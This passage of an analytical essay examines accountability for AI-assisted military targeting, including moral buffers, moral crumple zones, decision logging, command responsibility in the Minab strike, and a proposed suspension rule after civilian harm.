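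Sari and Evans (2026) object in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that if people must check every output themselves, targeting slows to human speed again and the system loses much of its purpose. Some of the benefit would remain, since software can still gather the reports and images that a reviewer needs. But nobody can get the full increase in volume while also having a person carefully check each target.

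When even a minute's delay is too long, people can do some of the thinking beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", through which commanders would deliberate and take responsibility before an operation begins. A ship's captain could decide in port which kinds of contact the crew may engage without further approval. This works only for situations the captain can foresee, and a captain could easily fail to consider an airliner climbing out of a military airfield during a gunfight.

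### The moral buffer

Longer reviews help little if reviewers don't feel the decision is theirs. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions.

Cummings's argument is partly about physical and emotional distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when they could not. Cummings thought a missile-planning tool with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature could also make killing feel remote. Cummings also argued that people treat computers as agents that can carry responsibility. Hospitals used a program called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its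 designers intended doctors only to consult it, but Cummings feared that after many accurate predictions, a doctor ending life support could come to feel that the computer had made the decision.

Milgram's evidence concerns distance more than software. A planner a thousand miles from the target is remote with or without Maven. Filler also cites research on drone crews, who watch people in high definition for long periods and often feel close to them and suffer lasting moral injury. The words "naval facility" in a file may distance a reader far more than live video would. Cummings suggested that a moral buffer might exist but did not measure it, although Skitka's experiment on solo monitoring gives the idea some support.

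To reduce social loafing, Cummings proposed involving as few people as possible in each decision, which conflicts with the rule requiring two reviewers. One person with 36 minutes is probably the better choice unless the second reviewer looks at different evidence.

### The moral crumple zone

Operators who feel too little responsibility before a decision may be blamed too much afterwards. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over it.

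One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right response, the warning sounded again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much lower down that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

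The police reacted similarly when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine. Investigators had worked for months before the public heard of the accidents, so there was no early rush to blame the technicians. Elish studied public perceptions, not legal liability.

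The closest military case in the earlier inquiries is the Patriot tactical director, whom an Army board recommended reprimanding even though the crews had followed their training. Minab is less clear because the leaks did not single out an operator, so it is too early to say that one has taken the blame. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* still objects to the leaked finding of "human error", because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

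The concept can also be used to excuse too much. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target and a quota to meet had little control, but one who had 36 minutes and opened nothing did have control and can fairly be blamed.

### Records and blame

Logging can make commanders answerable, as its supporters argue, but only if the records show what the commander knew and decided. According to Just Security, the Senate bills give little guidance on what the records must contain. A log that includes an analyst's clicks but not the commander's quota mostly shows what the analyst did.

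The argument also assumes that someone with authority will read the records and act on them. *Responses to Questions for the Record* (Shamsi, 2022) cites a New York Times report in which the Pentagon's own documents revealed basic flaws in how it had dismissed claims of civilian casualties. Those documents did not prevent the flawed dismissals. Filler distinguishes traceability, which means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which means that a person has to answer for the result. Records are often necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The Vincennes tapes, for example, were needed to correct the first account of the shootdown.

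Critics argue that records protect officers who signed without checking. Records do this only if an investigator accepts a signature as proof of a check. An investigator can't tell careless officers from careful ones when the form contains only a name and the word "verified", and the careless ones benefit. But if the log also shows that an officer never opened the image, the signature becomes evidence against that officer.

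Records can protect commanders more reliably than they protect the officers who sign. After a wrongful strike, a general can produce 1,000 signed justifications and argue that the staff certified every target. Filler warns of this pattern, in which blame falls mainly on junior staff and is spread thinly among their superiors. A simple countermeasure would be for the same record to show how many nominations arrived that day, how many reviewers were on shift and how many minutes each target received. An investigator could then see the general's decisions as well as the analysts'.

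Another claim is that fear of blame makes operators follow the machine. This requires them to expect more blame for overriding it than for obeying it. They often will, because wrong rejections tend to come to light sooner than wrongful strikes. After a wrong rejection, the log contains both the correct recommendation and the operator's decision, so the operator can be blamed and the developer can cite the case as a success. When an operator accepts bad advice, civilians in another country bear the harm, and the operator can blame the software, the database and the colleague who also signed.

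Elish's argument partly undercuts the claim, because operators who expect to take the blame for the machine's failures have good reason to check it. But Elish expects operators to be blamed in this way, as "moral crumple zones", mainly after highly publicised accidents, and most wrongful strikes get little publicity.

The blame an officer can expect for a mistake depends on how often superiors discover that kind of mistake. Suppose, for example, that they discover half of all wrongful rejections and assign 2 points of blame for each, but discover only 5% of wrongful approvals and assign 10 points for each. On average, a wrongful rejection then brings the officer 1 point of blame and a wrongful approval 0.5. If *q* is the officer's estimate of the chance that a nomination is right, the expected blame is *q* for rejecting it and 0.5 × (1 − *q*) for approving it. An officer who cared only about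 avoiding blame would approve any nomination they thought had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

If audits uncovered 40% of wrongful approvals, the same officer's average loss from each one would rise to 4 points, and the officer would approve only nominations with more than an 80% chance of being correct. Superiors could reach the same threshold by making the penalty eight times harsher instead, but harsh penalties also encourage people to hide mistakes.

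No one has tested whether officers behave like this. The Canadian judges and lawyers used software to lower their own risk, which is some evidence that officers might too. In the accountability experiments, being held accountable helped students but had no clear effect on pilots, so professionals may respond less than the arithmetic implies.

### What a reasonable commander knew

According to *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* (2024), the law almost always defines war crimes in attack decisions by the attacker's conduct rather than the result, although the result can serve as evidence. A destroyed school, for example, does not by itself prove a war crime. Decision records matter in court because they can show what a commander had seen before the strike.

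Sari and Evans apply the legal test to a fictional case from British defence guidance. An AI system recommends an urgent strike based on flawed data about where civilians are, and many die. The commander could have lawfully relied on the system if testing and expert advice gave good grounds for confidence in it and the commander also considered other available information. The commander could also have acted lawfully if the staff had checked the output. Without either safeguard, the commander was acting on something "no better than flipping a coin", and the deaths would be a violation of the law rather than an honest mistake. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would want the test results the commander had received and a list of the other reports the staff opened.

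A state can violate the law without any individual having committed a crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the Minab strike almost certainly breached the duty of precaution, but to convict an individual, prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge as well. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" under command responsibility, which can make commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they "should have known" about. Commanders must also seek out reasonably available information, so they could not simply accept the software's recommendations.

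Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and software lacks the intent to commit one. Judges would therefore have to find a guilty person lower in the chain of command or stretch the doctrine considerably. Scharf and Bazzy also accept that the "should have known" standard is hard to apply when nobody can see how a system reached its output.

Responsibility is easier to assign when people warned against a strike. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom an AI system had roughly located from intercepted calls. Commanders approved it despite warnings within the military that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. If those warnings reached the people who approved the strike, they knew the danger regardless of what the software recommended. Just Security mentions reports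 that commanders also bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If the inquiry confirms this, "human error" would include a decision to disregard a warning, which is much harder to excuse than ignorance.

Military discipline may be a more realistic route to accountability than a war crimes trial. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) argues that Article 92 of the American military code requires proof only that a legal duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it. But this is easier to prove against the analyst who had to verify the target than against the general who set the pace. Removal from command reaches more senior officers. Filler's example is a Navy captain who loses command after a negligent collision, despite being asleep at the time, because captains answer for whether their crews can act responsibly without them.

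### Secrecy and the people further back

Most of the evidence for these judgments is secret. Lawfare describes the Minab inquiry as a fact-finding investigation ordered by a commander and led by a general outside the chain of command of those involved. The general is independent of the people who planned the strike but is still part of the military. Families and foreign courts cannot read the logs, and members of Congress can read only what the Pentagon gives them.

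Governments have good reason to hide how they intercept calls, but much less reason to hide the age of an image or how long a reviewer spent on a file. Secrecy on this scale is partly a choice, since the Pentagon published its investigation of the Vincennes shootdown the same year it happened.

Sari and Evans explain that the Geneva Conventions bind states, and that developers' legal obligations mostly arise indirectly, through contracts, export licences and national criminal law. In Britain, a supplier's employee who aids or abets a grave breach of the conventions can be liable. But these rules mainly concern how people use a system rather than how its makers design it.

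Scharf and Bazzy would extend criminal liability to developers and procurement officers whose choices shape which people a system selects. This makes sense for someone who knowingly conceals a serious defect, but is much less convincing for a programmer who trained a vehicle detector years earlier and had no say in where an army used it. If everyone who touched the system counts as a commander, a court will also struggle to decide whose failure mattered.

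Better certification could assign some of this responsibility before anyone dies. Elish notes that aviation regulators certify an autopilot as software, although it works only together with a pilot. If an accident arises from the interaction between them, no certificate covers the fault, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Targeting software has the same problem. If a buyer tested the software together with a staff working at wartime speed, the supplier would have to answer for a confusing display and senior officers for the workload they approved.

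### A pause after civilian harm

Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress require a pause when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The AI system involved would be suspended from comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role in public. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team that exceeds its "error budget" stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem. Air forces similarly ground a type of aircraft after an unexplained crash.

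The proposal fills a gap, since Just Security found that the Senate bills do not cover reviews after a strike that harmed civilians. The Red Cross has separately recommended re-testing or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. The risk of a month-long pause in using Maven would also give commanders a reason to pay for more reviewers beforehand, even if no court could convict them.

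But suspending the software may not remove the fault, which at Minab began in the target database. A better rule might suspend strikes on the affected kind of target, such as buildings whose database entries nobody has checked against a recent image, no matter which tool nominated them.

The trigger for suspension is another weakness, because an enemy could invent a massacre to disable a system. Someone therefore has to judge whether the evidence is credible, and a command that wants to keep using the system has a strong reason to reject it. Staff may also report less if they know that a report will take away their tools. An outside auditor with security clearance could use the logs to make the initial finding within a few days, and the suspension could end automatically unless the auditor renewed it. Staff would still need a way to defend themselves during those days, so the rule should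 exempt defence against an attack already under way.
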